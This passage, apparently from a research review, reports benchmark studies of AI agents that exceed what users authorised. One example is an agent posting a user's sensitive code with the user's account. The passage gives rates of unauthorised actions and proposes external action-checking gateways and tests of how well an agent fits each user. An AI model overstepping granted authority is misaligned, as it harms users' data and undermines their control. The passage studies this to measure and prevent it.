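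In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks where the limits mostly followed from the request. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

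The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. They deliberately left unauthorised actions technically possible. Agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. Agents that completed more tasks did not take unauthorised actions less often.

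| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
| Action directly harmful or not | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Hostile instructions or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asked the user first or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes |

In the second comparison, the agents were hardly more restrained when overstepping would cause direct harm. This is worrying for the act-or-ask rule, which requires more certainty as the possible loss grows. The third comparison suggests that defending against attackers isn't enough, because everyday circumstances caused agents to overstep more often than attacks did.

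The 19.2% figure does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The tasks came from situations where agents had already gone wrong, which raises the rate. But the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

Asking the user may not have caused the lower rate in the last row either. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and area of life, but the agents may have asked more in tasks where the limit was easier to see. Even if asking caused the whole difference, agents that always asked would still have overstepped in 14% of runs. The simulated user was also ideal, since it was designed to refuse every unauthorised proposal and never got tired.

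These rates are much worse than the near-perfect rule-following in DelegationBench, but the two results are compatible because the tests differed. Pochampally's rules stated the limit outright, next to a single decision, while the agents in AuthorizationBench usually had to infer it from the request and keep to it through a whole task. Learning Paul's threshold to a tenth of a percentage point is of little use if the assistant oversteps it in one task out of ten. The developer should therefore put the learned limit in a separate program that checks each action, as in Ou's gateway, rather than rely on the agent to remember it.

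### Why majority labels can't test fit to one person

Neither benchmark can show whether an agent suits a particular user. AuthorizationBench gives each task one fixed boundary, and DelegationBench uses the majority view of three computer-science students. The students agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

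One student disagreed with the majority in almost half the scenarios that had a majority answer. An agent that always matched the majority would therefore score 100% on the benchmark but agree with the average student only 84% of the time. The gap can be larger for an individual student. Pochampally found that one model's agreement changed by up to 25.3 percentage points depending on which student's answers were used as the standard.

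Personalisation can even lower such a score. Suppose Ingrid wants her assistant to buy certain fares without asking, while Paul and Sofia want it to ask. The majority label is "ask", so an assistant that does what Ingrid wants is marked wrong on each of those fares.

A high score doesn't show that an agent notices what matters, either. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the majority in 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But the rule gave different answers in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action.

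A test of personal fit would compare an agent's decisions with the same user's later decisions. The most direct check is to swap users' models. If the assistant serves Paul as well with Ingrid's model as with his own, it has learned nothing useful about him. With the earlier figures for 100 bookings, Ingrid would lose 50 with her own settings and 100 with Paul's, while Paul would lose 100 with his own and 500 with hers. Accuracy alone would not show these differences, because both users want 99% of the bookings. The test has to count false allows and needless questions separately and weight them by how much each user minds them.

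The test should also compare the personal model with a classifier shared by all users, because Paul's model could fit him better than Ingrid's does and still be worse than the shared one. Wu, Yang and colleagues' study of data-sharing permissions came close to such a test because it reported errors for each person, but its questions were hypothetical.

Suppose 500 people use an assistant for six months. For 50 randomly chosen actions per person, the assistant records what it would have done and then asks the user. Fifty answers are too few to measure Paul's own rate of false allows, but the 25,000 answers together could show whether personal models work better than a common one. The 2,500 answers from the most cautious tenth of users could show whether the models work worse for people like him than they do on average. If the rate of false allows in this group were 2%, the test would measure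 it to within roughly half a percentage point.

After some approvals, the assistant should also ask whether the user would have preferred not to be asked, since the approval alone doesn't show this. Repeating a few questions weeks later would separate real differences between users from inconsistent answers, which isn't possible with DelegationBench's single set of labels.

The researchers would then have to give the assistant real tools and check whether it keeps to the limits it has learned. If it buys Paul an unwanted ticket, it may have misjudged what he would accept, or it may have known he wouldn't accept the ticket and bought it anyway. More answers from Paul would help only with the first problem.
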